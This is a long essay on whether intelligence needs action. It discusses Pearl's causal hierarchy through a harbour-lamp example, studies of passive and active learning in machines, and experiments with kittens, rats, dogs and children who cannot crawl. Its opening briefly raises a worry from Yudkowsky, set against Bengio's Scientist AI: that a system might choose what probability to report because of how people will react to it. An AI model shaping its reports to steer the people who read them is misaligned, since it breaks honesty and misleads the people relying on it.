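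A Scientist AI used in this way would not be strictly passive, for the same reason that the box with a display stops being passive once the harbourmaster acts on its forecasts. Bengio and colleagues want to remove the step at which a system chooses an output because of the effects that output will have. Yudkowsky's warning about text-only systems applies here, since the design would have to ensure that the system reports a probability because the evidence supports it, and never because of what people will do when they read it. His argument about inner action also applies, because a system that had to search through an enormous number of theories would need a way to choose which to examine, and the designers would want that choice to serve only efficient calculation.

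In January 2026, *AI and World Models* still described Scientist AI as a proposal, and noted that Bengio had not explicitly defined how much its world model should cover, including whether it should cover people's social and mental lives. The proposal therefore doesn't yet provide evidence that a system without goals can understand the world as well as an agent can. But the design isn't obviously incoherent, which makes it harder to treat the question as closed. Scientist AI would also draw on the results of many human experiments, so even if it succeeded, someone could argue that its understanding depended on the actions of the people who carried them out.

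### Whether interaction is part of intelligence

Some arguments for the constitutive claim rest on embodiment, and these are easy to answer. Brock (2024), in *Intelligence as Computation*, points out that every intelligence has a physical form, whether it is a thought in a brain or a calculation on a chip, so "embodied intelligence" isn't a separate kind. He sees the habit of contrasting the body with the brain, which is part of the body, as a trace of the old division between mind and body. The harbour box has a body too, and what it can perceive depends on where its gauge is and which way its camera points. Brock is more sympathetic to the claim that intelligence arises from an agent's interactions with its surroundings, an idea that needs a separate argument.

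The usual argument starts from the well-established fact that action and perception are tightly linked in animals, but it doesn't follow that one is part of the other. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa have long criticised the step from "x constantly affects y" to "x is part of y". A sailing boat's movement depends on the wind at every moment, but the wind is not part of the boat. An enactivist can reply that intelligence is more like sailing than like the boat, because sailing is an interaction between boat and wind and can't happen without wind. The disagreement is over which comparison is right, and the close link between action and perception in animals is consistent with both.

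We can test the two comparisons on a machine that has directed harbour traffic for ten years before engineers disconnect its outputs. It still receives the same readings and works out what each ship should do, but its signals no longer reach anyone. On the developmental claim alone, the machine can be just as intelligent as before, because it has already had its practice. The constitutive claim implies that its intelligence vanished when the engineers disconnected it and will return intact when they reconnect it. That is a strange thing to say about intelligence, though not about sailing, and it would be even stranger to say about a person who is suddenly paralysed.

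The enactivist might answer that the disconnected machine could still direct traffic if someone reconnected it, much as Ryle's sleeping French speaker still knows French. But then intelligence is an ability to interact, and a system can have that ability without using it. On this view, the only relevant difference between the disconnected machine and the original box, which never had any practice, is what each is able to do. If the box could have learned enough by watching to guide ships on its first day with a siren, that difference would disappear.

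## What can be learned by watching alone

The box could guide ships on its first day with a siren only if watching the harbour had taught it what its own signals would cause. Kevin Mitchell argues in *Intelligence requires agency* that a learner must prevent X to find out whether X causes Y, which implies that watching could not teach the box this. He concludes that systems that only receive data will not become generally intelligent, and that they need to act on a real or simulated world and see how it responds. His premise is close to a mathematical result, but his conclusion is less secure, because the data a system receives can include what happened when somebody else prevented X.

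### Seeing, doing and imagining

The mathematical result comes from work on causation by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, divides questions about the world into three levels:

- *Association*: how should seeing one thing change what I expect of another? A shopper who buys toothpaste, for example, is more likely to buy floss. The notation is P(y | x).
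- *Intervention*: what will happen if someone changes something? A shop might ask what doubling a price would do to its sales. The notation is P(y | do(x)), where do(x) means that someone sets X to x from outside.
- *Counterfactual*: what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different? Joe had only two years of college, and we ask what he would earn now if he had finished. The notation is P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y if X had been x, given that they were in fact x′ and y′.

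In Pearl's causal hierarchy, answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Pearl concludes that nobody can infer the effects of interventions from passive observation alone, "regardless of how big the data".

Suppose a red lamp on the pier shines unpredictably on half of all mornings. The ferry stays in port on 90% of the mornings when the lamp is on, and sails on 90% of the mornings when it is off. Perhaps the captain obeys the lamp but makes a mistake one morning in ten. Or perhaps he never looks at the lamp, and he and the lamp-keeper both listen to the same gale warnings. The keeper lights the lamp exactly when there is a warning, while the captain follows the warnings nine times in ten.

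| | The captain obeys the lamp | Both men follow the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp on, ferry stays | 45% of mornings | 45% of mornings |
| Lamp on, ferry sails | 5% | 5% |
| Lamp off, ferry stays | 5% | 5% |
| Lamp off, ferry sails | 45% | 45% |
| Chance that the ferry stays if someone switches the lamp on regardless | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Let X = 1 mean that the lamp is on and Y = 1 mean that the ferry stays in port. P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is 0.9 in both stories. But P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.9 if the captain obeys the lamp and 0.5 if he doesn't, because he then stays in port as often as usual. Someone who sees only the lamp and the ferry will find the same frequencies in either story, however many mornings they watch. Even Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction, could not determine from these records which story is true.

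The example is typical. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) describes the hierarchy as strict and refers to the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues published in 2022. Roughly, the theorem implies that for almost any system there is another that looks exactly the same to an observer but responds differently to some intervention.

As long as everyone in the harbour carries on as before, this does not affect the box's ferry forecasts, which will be right nine mornings in ten whichever story is true. But suppose the harbour board orders the keeper to leave the lamp on all winter. A box that has learned only the association will then forecast every morning that the ferry will stay, and if the shared-warning story is true, it will be wrong half the time. So even a system that only watches needs some causal knowledge to predict well where others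 intervene.

People who intervene face a similar limit one level up, on questions about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose an experiment has established that the captain responds to the lamp in the proportions above. He might obey it nine mornings in ten and do the opposite on the other. Or he might obey it eight mornings in ten, stay in port whatever it shows on one, and sail whatever it shows on the remaining one. Either way, he stays on 90% of mornings with the lamp on and 10% of mornings with it off. Suppose the lamp was on one morning and the ferry stayed. Had the lamp been off, the captain would certainly have sailed under the first pattern, but only with probability 8/9 under the second. No experiment with the lamp can tell the two patterns apart, because nobody can observe the same morning with the lamp both on and off.

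Pearl says that answering counterfactual questions takes a model of the mechanisms, or at least some assumptions about them. Mitchell objects that a watcher lacks the relevant counterfactuals. Strictly speaking, an experimenter lacks them too and has to fill the gap with assumptions, so it would be odd not to let a watcher do the same.

### How a watcher can get past the limit

An assumption about which things affect which can turn observations into an answer about an intervention. Suppose that the box also hears the gale warnings, and that the keeper is careless, lighting the lamp on 80% of mornings with a warning and 20% of the others. The ferry stays in port at these rates:

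| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| Gale warning | 90% | 70% |
| No warning | 30% | 10% |

Overall, the ferry stays on 78% of mornings with the lamp on and 22% of mornings with it off, so the lamp seems to matter enormously. But most of the mornings with the lamp on also had a warning. Pearl gives the formula that corrects for this, where Z is the warning:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ over z of P(y | x, z) × P(z)

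Warnings come on half of all mornings, so the ferry would stay in port with probability ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.6 if someone switched the lamp on, and 0.4 if someone switched it off. The lamp's real effect is therefore 20 percentage points instead of 56. The box could calculate this without touching the lamp.

The answer is right only if nothing else influences both the keeper and the captain. Pearl points out that these data can neither support nor refute that assumption. The calculation also needs some mornings when the lamp and the warning disagree, and there are none with the keeper who never misses a warning.

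A watcher who assumes nothing about hidden causes can still rule some things out. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) examines what observers can learn when the data don't determine the size of an effect. In the original example, the lamp was on and the ferry stayed on 45% of mornings, and the lamp was on and the ferry sailed on another 5%. Switching the lamp on would have changed nothing on those mornings. The lamp was off on the remaining half, and we don't know what the ferry would have done had it been on. So the probability that the ferry stays if someone switches the lamp on is between 0.45 and 0.95. This excludes the possibility that the lamp usually makes the captain sail, but it doesn't settle whether he obeys the lamp.

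Patterns among three or more variables sometimes reveal the direction of cause and effect. Suppose that ferries tend to be late at low tide and in strong winds, but the tides and winds are unrelated. If late ferries caused low tides, strong winds would go with low tides too, because they go with late ferries. They don't, so a watcher can conclude that late ferries don't cause low tides, unless two influences happen to cancel out. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that observations alone determine the full causal structure only in a few special cases.

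Someone who shares Mitchell's view might ask where a watcher's assumptions come from. People have some idea of what can affect what before they look at any data, and they may owe much of it to years of pushing and dropping things. Nobody has moved the moon to see whether the tides would follow, yet we know that the moon is their main cause. We know this partly because the laws of motion and gravity that explain the tides also explain falling stones and pendulums, which people can experiment on. The tides example therefore refutes the claim that we can learn what X causes only by preventing X, but not the weaker claim that causal knowledge must start with experiments on something. One objection to the weaker claim is that evolution or an engineer could supply a learner with its first assumptions.

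A watcher can also learn from accidents that work like experiments. If a wiring fault switches the lamp on at random, whatever the weather, the box can compare what the ferry does on those mornings with what it does when the fault leaves the lamp off, just as it could if an experimenter had controlled the lamp. *Actively Obtaining Environmental Feedback for Autonomous Action Evaluation Without Predefined Measurements* (2026) describes a similar test. One version of an agent switched factors on and off to find out which of them caused a result, while another watched the factors change at random. The version that intervened needed 2.95 queries on average and never more than 6. The version that watched needed 5.29 on average and occasionally 15 or 16. Watching was less efficient, but it worked because random changes have no hidden common cause with the result.

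Finally, a watcher can learn from other agents' interventions. If the harbourmaster tosses a coin each morning for a year to decide whether to light the lamp, and the box hears him announce the result, the box gets the same evidence about the lamp as he does. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the data in a scientific paper still come from interventions when we read the paper instead of writing it. They argue that much of the text on the internet also contains evidence from interventions, since it includes reports of experiments and accounts of people debugging their programs.

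"Passive" describes a learner whose outputs don't affect what it observes, whereas "observational" describes data from a system that nobody has disturbed. Mitchell's argument moves from the first to the second. Pearl's limit applies to observational data, whoever collects them, and a passive learner may have much better data than that. It's also possible for an active agent to have only observational data. The conscientious lamp-keeper, for example, switches the lamp himself every morning, but because he always follows the warnings, his logbook contains exactly the frequencies in the first table. He won't find out whether the captain looks at the lamp until he lights it on a morning without a warning.

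This also makes it misleading to assign whole machine learning methods to Pearl's levels. A table in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) does so by matching the level of association with supervised and unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from a fixed set of data. But if that data contains the results of a thousand clinical trials, the system has information about interventions.

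### Learning to experiment from recordings

A system that has been told what others discovered may still be unable to discover things itself. Lampinen and colleagues therefore studied whether a system could learn how to experiment purely from recordings, and then discover causes that were not in them.

They argue that this is possible in principle. In their example, an expert faces a system of n variables with unknown connections. The expert sets each variable in turn, sees what changes, and then uses the results to reach some goal. A learner that imitates many recordings of this process can easily pick up the experimenting phase, since the routine is always the same. Once it has carried out that routine on a new system, it has all the information the expert would have had. It then has to reason from that evidence to work out what to do next, which Pearl's limit does not prevent.

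To see whether this works in practice, they used five variables, A to E, whose connections changed in every episode. The agent had five steps in which it could set variables to a high or low value and observe the effects. It was then told to make one variable as large as possible. It learned only by imitating recordings of an expert, in which the connections could take any of 1,277 forms. D did not influence E, directly or indirectly, in any of these forms. The tests used systems in which E depended most strongly on D, or on some other variable acting through D.

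The agent came close to the best possible score on these systems. Its choices matched the expert's much better than they matched simple rules of thumb, such as repeating whatever intervention had given the highest value or setting the variable most correlated with the target. In a version with ten variables, where a cue marked five as relevant, it also learned to experiment on exactly those five, including in combinations it had never seen. It did less well on new systems when the recordings covered 428 forms of connection instead of 1,277, and badly when they covered 195.

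Lampinen and colleagues tried the same idea on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only by predicting text. In a written game, the model could change the colour, shape or texture of one of three identical objects, choose an object, and learn whether it had earned a reward. The reward went to an object that was unique in one of these features, but the model was not told which feature mattered. In the final round, each object was unique in a different feature. The prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the features ever determined the reward. When the third feature determined it, the model could still discover this and choose correctly, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. This was a toy problem, but Chinchilla had learned only passively, so the result is more informative than later successes by models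 with mixed training.

All of this depends on the learner being able to intervene once training is over. When the agent spent the experimenting phase only observing the undisturbed variables, in both training and testing, it scored much lower, though still better than with no such phase. We would expect this from Pearl's hierarchy, because the agent had learned a method from recordings, and the method needs interventions to work on. The interventions needn't be the agent's own, however, since by the argument about scientific papers it would have had the same information from watching someone else set the variables.

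This matters for the developmental question because Mitchell does not separate the skill of finding causes from knowledge of a particular system's causes. A learner can apparently acquire the skill without ever acting, but to learn the causes in an unfamiliar system, it usually needs good assumptions or someone to intervene in that system. On this evidence, the silent box could in principle learn from a harbourmaster's experiments how to test a new lamp, and start testing once it had a switch. Lampinen and colleagues caution that their systems had only a handful of variables, no feedback loops and few possible experiments, and they expect that training with real interaction will generally give more reliable results.

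### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A system that has learned by watching an expert can make serious mistakes when it takes over. Suppose the harbourmaster sounds a siren whenever his radar shows a ship near the breakwater, and the box's camera can't see that far. The box learns, correctly, that the siren means a ship. The engineers then give the box control of the siren and program it to do what the harbourmaster would probably do. One night it sounds the siren on a guess, hears it, and becomes certain that there is a ship.

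Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this a self-delusion and explain it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A system that has watched the expert many times, without knowing where the prize was, learns that whichever box is opened contains the prize. When the system has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random. If it treats its own choice a like the expert's, it calculates P(prize | a) = 1. The correct figure is P(prize | do(a)) = ½, since a random choice gives no information about where the prize is.

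The error can persist despite evidence against it. In another of their examples, a player has five slot machines. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best but plays it only 60% of the time, and plays each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose an imitator tries machine 3 and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely on a bad machine as on the best one, so the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other machine, should fall by two-thirds. But if the imitator treats its own choice as the expert's, it also reasons that the expert would be six times as likely to play machine 3 if it were the best. Dividing the odds by three and multiplying them by six doubles them, so the imitator becomes more confident in machine 3 each time it loses. In one of the runs that Ortega and colleagues show, the deluded imitator plays machine 3 on 19 of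 20 turns and wins five times, although machine 1 is the best. The three imitators that treat their own choices as interventions all play machine 1 on most of the last few turns.

The same can happen to a language model. It learns from text that people wrote using knowledge it can't see, and in conversation it reads its own sentences along with the user's. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant's chatbot that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu, says so, and then takes its own statement as evidence that they are. They add that the problem is small when the conversation contains enough information to settle the question.

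Ortega and colleagues propose having the expert present during training, to say what he would have done at each point while the learner makes its own choices. Recordings generally can't provide this, because if the learner opens the left-hand box where the recorded expert opened the right-hand one, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. The researchers conclude that recordings are generally not enough to train a system to imitate experts without some assumptions about what the experts knew.

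This is compatible with what Lampinen and colleagues found two years later. In their task with five variables, the expert starts out ignorant and the learner sees all of its experiments, so the learner knows everything that the expert's later choices depend on. Ortega and colleagues agree that there is no delusion in such cases. Watching an expert is good preparation for acting if the learner can see the expert's reasons, but it is risky otherwise. Lampinen and colleagues also found that explanations can help where the recordings alone are ambiguous, which makes sense because an explanation makes the expert's reasons visible.

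While the box remains sealed, it can't make this mistake, because it takes no actions that it could misinterpret. Imagining the box's first day with a siren is one way to answer the developmental question, but the box might forecast ships perfectly and still misuse the siren that night.

### Learning from video

The experiments described so far used small artificial problems. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025) tested how much of the physical world a system could learn from ordinary video. The researchers, at Meta, trained a model on more than a million hours of internet footage. They hid parts of each clip and had the model predict an abstract summary of the hidden parts instead of every pixel, so it could learn the path of a thrown ball without having to predict the position of each blade of grass. After training, the model was good at recognising movements and at predicting what a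 cook in a video would do one second later.

At that stage the model could not be used for planning, because its predictions did not account for an agent's actions. The researchers then froze it and trained a second component on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with the arm's positions. This component learned to predict how the scene would change after a given movement of the arm. To carry out a task, the system received a picture of the desired result, predicted the outcomes of many possible movements, made the one whose outcome was closest to that picture, and then observed the scene again.

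Assran and colleagues tested their model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, an existing system that had learned by imitating over a million recorded robot movements.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 with robot training | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
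| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The model trained on more than 16,000 hours of video for every hour of robot data, which suggests that a system that has learned by watching may need to learn only a little more before it can act. Even the 62 hours of robot data were not the model's own experience, since people had steered the arm by remote control. The system was therefore passive throughout its training, in the sense used here, and learned what actions do from a record of other people's actions. It still needed that record to learn how to move things, after a million hours of video had taught it how they move.

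The experiment doesn't show how much the video contributed. Cosmos was trained on twenty million hours of video and then on the same robot recordings, but it failed every time to pick up an object and place it. The amount of video therefore can't explain why the other system did better. The successes were also modest, since the researchers had to try several camera positions to find one that worked and supplied pictures of the intermediate steps for the harder tasks.

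*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a much smaller amount of much more natural footage. A child wore a head-mounted camera from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers trained a neural network on 61 hours of the recordings, about 1% of the child's waking life, and transcripts of what people said. The network learned only to match images with words spoken at the same moment. On a test of picking the right picture for a word from four options, it scored 61.6%, against 25% for guessing. It scored 34.7% on pictures of single objects against a white background, which looked quite different from the footage. When the researchers shuffled the pairs of images and sentences before training, the score on the first test fell to 26.7%.

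The network had therefore learned what some everyday words refer to, which is only part of their meaning, without handling or asking about anything. But it wrongly associated "hand" with sand, because people mostly said the word while the child was playing with sand. A child could correct this mistake by holding up a clean hand and waiting for someone to name it, whereas a passive learner has to wait until the word and the sand happen to occur separately.

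Vong and colleagues also acknowledge that the child's own actions and attention helped the network. A toddler who wants to look at a ball turns towards it, picks it up and holds it close, and a parent then says "ball". The camera recorded the results. The internet videos, too, mostly showed people doing things that somebody had chosen to film. Both studies are good evidence that a *learner* need not act, but neither shows what it could learn in a world where nobody acted.

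### Watching compared with acting

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 directly compare the two ways of learning. They generally find that acting works better, but differ on why. *Online Identification of IT Systems through Active Causal Learning* (2025) describes software that learned how the parts of a computer system affect one another. When it learned passively, its errors remained high because a system in normal use visits only a small part of its possible range. When it chose its own interventions across the whole range, its errors fell steadily. The passive errors came from a lack of variety in the data rather than a hidden common cause, and more watching would fix this only if the system eventually did something unusual by itself. The harbour box has the same problem with lock gates that nobody ever shuts.

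People also benefit from acting. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) reports on adults learning rules in which an effect needs two causes together. Adults who only observe such cases tend to assume that either cause would be enough, and those who could explore for themselves did better. This may be partly because explorers choose more informative tests, but a follow-up experiment suggested that neither choosing tests nor forming hypotheses accounts for the whole advantage. Some of it may come from people's attention or motivation, in which case a machine that attends equally well to everything it receives might not need to act to get that part of the benefit.

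*Causality in the human niche* (2025) observes that intervening makes causal learning far simpler, and that much research has focused on the harder problem of learning from observation alone. It also lists demonstration and explanation among the ways people learn causes. Human learning is therefore a poor example of either purely passive or purely active learning. Almost everything an adult knows about what causes cancer or inflation comes from other people's investigations.

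The most capable language models learned most of what they know from text, but they also learned by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. Their ability to design experiments and find faults in programs therefore doesn't by itself show that passive learning is enough. It doesn't show that Mitchell is right either, because the trial and error built on what the models had already learned from an enormous amount of text, and a model that started with practice alone might have made no progress. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) adds that reinforcement learning and causal learning have different aims. A reinforcement learner finds out about its environment only as far as this brings more reward, so a model can learn to give correct answers without learning what makes them correct.

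A cleaner test would give two learners the same data and let only one of them choose what to do. In 2021, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney did this with neural networks learning to play Atari video games. One network played, and a second network of the same design trained on the first one's games. The second usually played far worse, and much of the difference came from gaps in the recordings. When the first network overrated a bad move, it tried the move, lost points and corrected itself. The second overrated different moves, which the first had seldom made, so nothing in the recordings corrected it. An active learner's mistakes determine what it sees next, while a passive learner gets the data it needs to correct a mistake only if another learner has made the same one. This advantage doesn't come from special access to causes, since both networks learned from the same interventions.

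## Animals and people who could observe but not act

Psychologists compared active and passive learners long before anyone did so with neural networks. They let one animal act, gave a second animal the same view of the results, and then tested both. These experiments are harder to interpret than those with networks that start untrained, because animals start moving before birth, and what an animal learns by watching may depend on what it has already learned by acting.

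### The kitten carousel

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment on ten pairs of kittens, most of which had never been in the light. For three hours a day, each pair went into a lit drum with striped walls. One kitten wore a harness and walked in circles. The other rode in a small gondola at the opposite end of the same bar, and a linkage made the gondola copy the first kitten's turns. Both kittens therefore saw the stripes move in much the same way, but only the first caused the movement by walking.

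After about 30 hours on average, the walking kittens passed several tests of visually guided behaviour. They blinked at approaching objects and stretched out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table. They also avoided the deep side of a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just beneath one half and far below the other. The carried kittens did none of this, and on the cliff they stepped onto the deep side about as often as the shallow one. Their pupils reacted to light and their eyes followed moving objects, so they weren't blind. Held and Hein concluded that an animal has to see the effects of its own movements to learn to steer by sight. Enactivists and defenders of the sensorimotor theory of seeing have cited the experiment ever since.

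The carried kittens passed the tests after 48 hours of moving freely in a lit room. This was longer than the walking kittens had needed in the carousel, so it doesn't show that riding in the gondola had taught the carried kittens anything useful. Riding may even have held them back. Hein and colleagues found in 1970 that kittens that first rode and later walked needed more hours of walking before they stretched out their paws to an approaching surface than kittens that had walked from the start. Perhaps the kittens that rode first had learned that the scenery moves regardless of what they do with their legs, which was true only in the gondola.

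In another experiment from 1970, Hein and colleagues let each kitten use one eye while it walked and the other while it rode. The kittens later passed the tests when using the eye that had been open while they walked, but failed them when using the other. A general fear of moving can't explain this, because it would have affected each kitten's results with both eyes.

Richard Walk and colleagues suggested in 1988 that the passengers had paid less attention. They had some kittens, which couldn't walk about, watch toy cars race round a track, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to close a switch. Both groups later avoided the deep side of the cliff, but kittens that had spent a similar time in the light with nothing to hold their attention did not. The one-eye experiment doesn't rule out this explanation, since a kitten might have been less attentive whenever it was riding.

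The toy-car result is the best evidence that kittens don't have to walk to learn about depth. Other laboratories had trouble repeating the original carousel result, which is another reason not to rely heavily on it. But the kittens watching the cars weren't strictly passive, because they could turn their heads and eyes to follow the cars, which changed what they saw next. In 1972, Hein and Rhea Diamond proposed that eye movements are the first step in learning to steer by sight and prepare the animal to learn from walking.

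The carried kittens had plenty of practice at walking, too, because between sessions they lived in the dark with their mothers and littermates and could move about as they liked. But they were carried whenever it was light, so they had never seen the results of walking.

### Reaching and walking through prisms

Held also studied adults, who had been connecting sight and movement all their lives. A prism in front of the eyes shifts everything to one side, so people at first reach to one side of what they want, but they correct the error with practice. In a 1958 experiment by Held and Hein, people looked at one hand through a prism while they moved it themselves, let an experimenter move it, or kept it still. Only those who had moved the hand themselves became better at marking the corners of a square.

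Held and Joseph Bossom found the same in 1961 with whole-body movement. People wearing prisms corrected their sense of direction if they walked about, but not if an experimenter pushed them in a wheelchair. Three years later, Held and Mikaelian let people drive the wheelchair themselves, but these people didn't adapt either. Being in control was therefore not enough, and Held and Mikaelian concluded that the practice has to involve the same kind of movement that needs correcting.

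Several other laboratories then found as much adaptation when someone else moved the participant, and a few found adaptation with no movement at all. Critics argued that people adapt because they notice that their hand looks to be in one place but feels to be in another. This mismatch occurs whoever moves the hand. By the late 1970s, most researchers had concluded that moving oneself helps but isn't essential.

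People's own movements can also affect what they see at a particular moment. Mark Wexler showed people patterns of visual motion that fitted more than one three-dimensional scene. What they saw depended on whether they had moved their heads themselves or an experimenter had moved them, even when the pattern was the same. The brain may use its commands to the muscles as evidence about what is moving. This is good evidence that action contributes to human vision, but people still saw a scene when the experimenter moved them.

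### Learning that doesn't show

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik (1930) studied rats that were free to act but had little reason to show what they knew. They ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze of T-shaped junctions once a day and counted the wrong turns. The first group always found food at the end and improved steadily. The second group never found food and improved only a little. *Tell me why*, a paper about memory for events, attributes that slight improvement to the small reward of getting out of the maze.

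The third group found no food for ten days and wandered about much as the second group did. Food appeared on the eleventh day, and by the next day the group's errors had dropped sharply. They soon did as well as the rats that had always found food, or slightly better. They can't have learned the whole maze from a single meal, so they must have been learning the layout during the ten days without food, when they seemed to make no progress. Tolman and Honzik called this *latent learning*.

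Anyone who judged the rats on the tenth day would have underestimated the third group, which was performing far below its capability. Like the harbour box that has a siren but no aim, these rats had no reason to use what they knew until they were given food.

Every rat in the experiment walked the maze itself, hit the dead ends and turned round. The experiment shows that rats can learn without a reward and without showing what they have learned. It does not show that they can learn a maze without acting, though people sometimes cite it as if it did.

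The latent learning result also doesn't show what form the rats' knowledge took. Tolman came to believe that rats have something like a map, partly because of a 1946 experiment in which rats that had learned a roundabout route to food seemed to choose a direct path when one became available. In their meta-analysis, *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, Duvelle and Grieves report that this result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence for such shortcuts. Latent learning doesn't require a map, since a rat could also make fewer errors by remembering which turns lead to dead ends.

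### Carried rats and paralysed dogs

In 1956, Harold McNamara, John Long and Edward Wike tested whether rats could learn a maze without walking through it. Some rats ran through a T-shaped maze with food in one arm, while others rode through it in a wire basket. When the rats could see many landmarks in the surrounding room, those that had ridden later chose the arm with food about as reliably as those that had run. The runners did better when the experimenters hid most of the landmarks.

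The carried rats had apparently learned where the food was. With landmarks in view, that was enough, because a rat that already knows how to walk can find its way to a place it recognises. Without landmarks, a rat can still succeed by habitually turning left or right at the junction, but the carried rats had no chance to form that habit. The rats had practised guiding their steps by sight since they were young, so they needed to learn only a fact about this maze, whereas the carried kittens lacked that general skill.

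Richard Solomon and Lucille Turner went further in 1962 by paralysing dogs while they learned. They first taught the dogs to prevent an electric shock by pressing a panel with the head when a light came on. They then gave the dogs a form of curare, which paralyses the muscles but leaves the subject conscious, as a human volunteer had confirmed in the 1940s. While the dogs lay paralysed on a ventilator, they heard two tones. A shock followed only one of the tones.

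After the drug wore off, Solomon and Turner played the tones again. The dogs tended to press the panel when they heard the tone that had come before a shock, but not the other tone. They had never pressed the panel in response to either tone before. They could not have learned the difference by moving or by feeling themselves move, as some theories of the time required.

Of these animals, the paralysed dogs came closest to being a silent system, because nothing they could do affected the next tone or shock. This kind of curare doesn't paralyse the heart, so a dog's pulse could still race at a tone, but a racing pulse doesn't prevent a shock. The dogs learned as passive agents to predict shocks, and later used the prediction to act.

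While paralysed, the dogs learned that a certain tone meant a shock. They could act on this later because they had already learned, in earlier practice with a light, that pressing the panel prevented shocks. Nobody had shown them that the panel would also work after a tone, so they had to generalise from the light. A dog without that practice might have been just as frightened by the tone, but it wouldn't have known to press the panel.

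### Children who have never crawled

Babies get better at finding hidden things at about the age when they begin to crawl. If an adult hides a toy several times in one place and then, in full view, hides it in another, young babies usually keep searching in the first place. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière (2014) write in *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* that babies of eight and a half months do better at this task if they can crawl or have moved about in a baby-walker. Another study found that babies with less than four weeks of such experience do no better than those with none.

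These are correlations, and babies who crawl early may be ahead in other ways. The long-term evidence is also mixed. One study found that people who had moved about early in infancy had better memory for visual and spatial information in adulthood. But Oudgenoeg-Paz and colleagues found no direct link between the age at which children first moved about and their spatial memory at four and six. The amount they explored predicted their memory better, and exploring includes playing with blocks and cups as well as walking.

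Children with spinal muscular atrophy provide a better test of whether moving about is necessary. This inherited disease destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. In type 2, symptoms appear between 6 and 18 months, and the children whom James Rivière and his colleagues studied had never crawled, walked or driven a powered wheelchair. Rivière's team compared them with healthy children of the same age in three experiments:

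| Task | Children with type 2 atrophy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find an object under one of several cups after the tray has turned halfway round | 12, aged 21 to 36 months | No difference between the groups |
| Find an object after an adult has moved it out of sight among three places | 14, aged 20 to 36 months | Children with atrophy did better |
| Understand and use words for spatial relations, in French | 12, aged 24 to 37 months | No difference in understanding; children with atrophy did better at using the words |

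The advantage in speech was clearest for "in front of" and "behind", which are among the hardest prepositions for young children. So a child can learn where hidden things are, and how to describe their location, without ever having crossed a room on their own. Like the kittens, these children had watched their surroundings while being carried, but they had not fallen behind on these tasks.

Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière offer two explanations. One is that close attention may make up for a lack of movement, as with Walk's kittens. Doctors have remarked on how closely these children watch what goes on around them. In the second experiment, they were slower than the other children to start reaching on the first trial but not on the second, so weak muscles can't be the whole reason for the delay. They may have been thinking harder about where to look.

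The other explanation is that the children act through other people. A two-year-old who can't fetch a toy can ask for it, watch an adult get it, and ask the adult to put it behind the sofa next time. This fits the children's unusually good command of spatial words. It also means that, like Yudkowsky's text-only AI, they are not passive agents. They could also act directly, by sitting up and reaching for a cup.

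The groups were small, and children whose nerves have developed unusually may learn differently from other children. The results still show that some children can acquire these abilities without moving about, but they are less useful as evidence of how most children acquire them.

Children with type 1 SMA, the more severe form, move much less and have worse outcomes. Most used to die before the age of two unless a machine helped them breathe, but new treatments let many live longer. Institut de Myologie's *Cognitive problems are common in children with SMA* describes a German study in which 11 of 20 children with type 1 had cognitive problems despite early treatment. Shapiro's *Children with SMA should be monitored for cognitive function* (2023) summarises another study, in which children who started treatment after their symptoms appeared were more likely to score below average than those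 who started before. Their scores were lowest after about a year and then rose steadily.

This could mean that a certain amount of movement is necessary and that children with type 2 have enough. But the disease comes from a shortage of a protein that cells throughout the body use, so it may harm the brain directly. Severe illness or a lack of oxygen may also harm it. Treatment restores some of the protein and some movement, so later improvement doesn't show which of the two helped. Good evidence is also scarce. *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy*, a systematic review of work up to 2019, found only nine studies that met its criteria. Some tests in this field have time limits or require movement, so a child may lose marks for weak hands.

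### Walkers, passengers and drivers

Donald Appleyard noticed in 1970 that bus passengers seem to know only their route through a city, while bus drivers have a much better idea of its layout. Drivers may learn more because they steer, or because they have to attend to the road. A person who explores on foot also gets information from the legs and from the balance organs of the inner ear. Chrastil and Warren (2011), in *Active and passive contributions to spatial learning*, argue that experiments have given mixed results because "active" covers too many things at once.

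Studies using virtual spaces on computer screens have produced conflicting results. In 1995, Patrick Péruch and colleagues found that people took shorter routes after exploring a virtual space with a joystick than after only watching a video. Two years later, Paul Wilson and colleagues had one person decide where to go and another press the keys. They found no difference in how well deciders, key-pressers and watchers pointed to landmarks, although all did better than people who had never seen the space. In a joint study by Wilson and Péruch, watchers who sat beside the explorer found their way better than the explorer did, but this difference disappeared in the next experiment.

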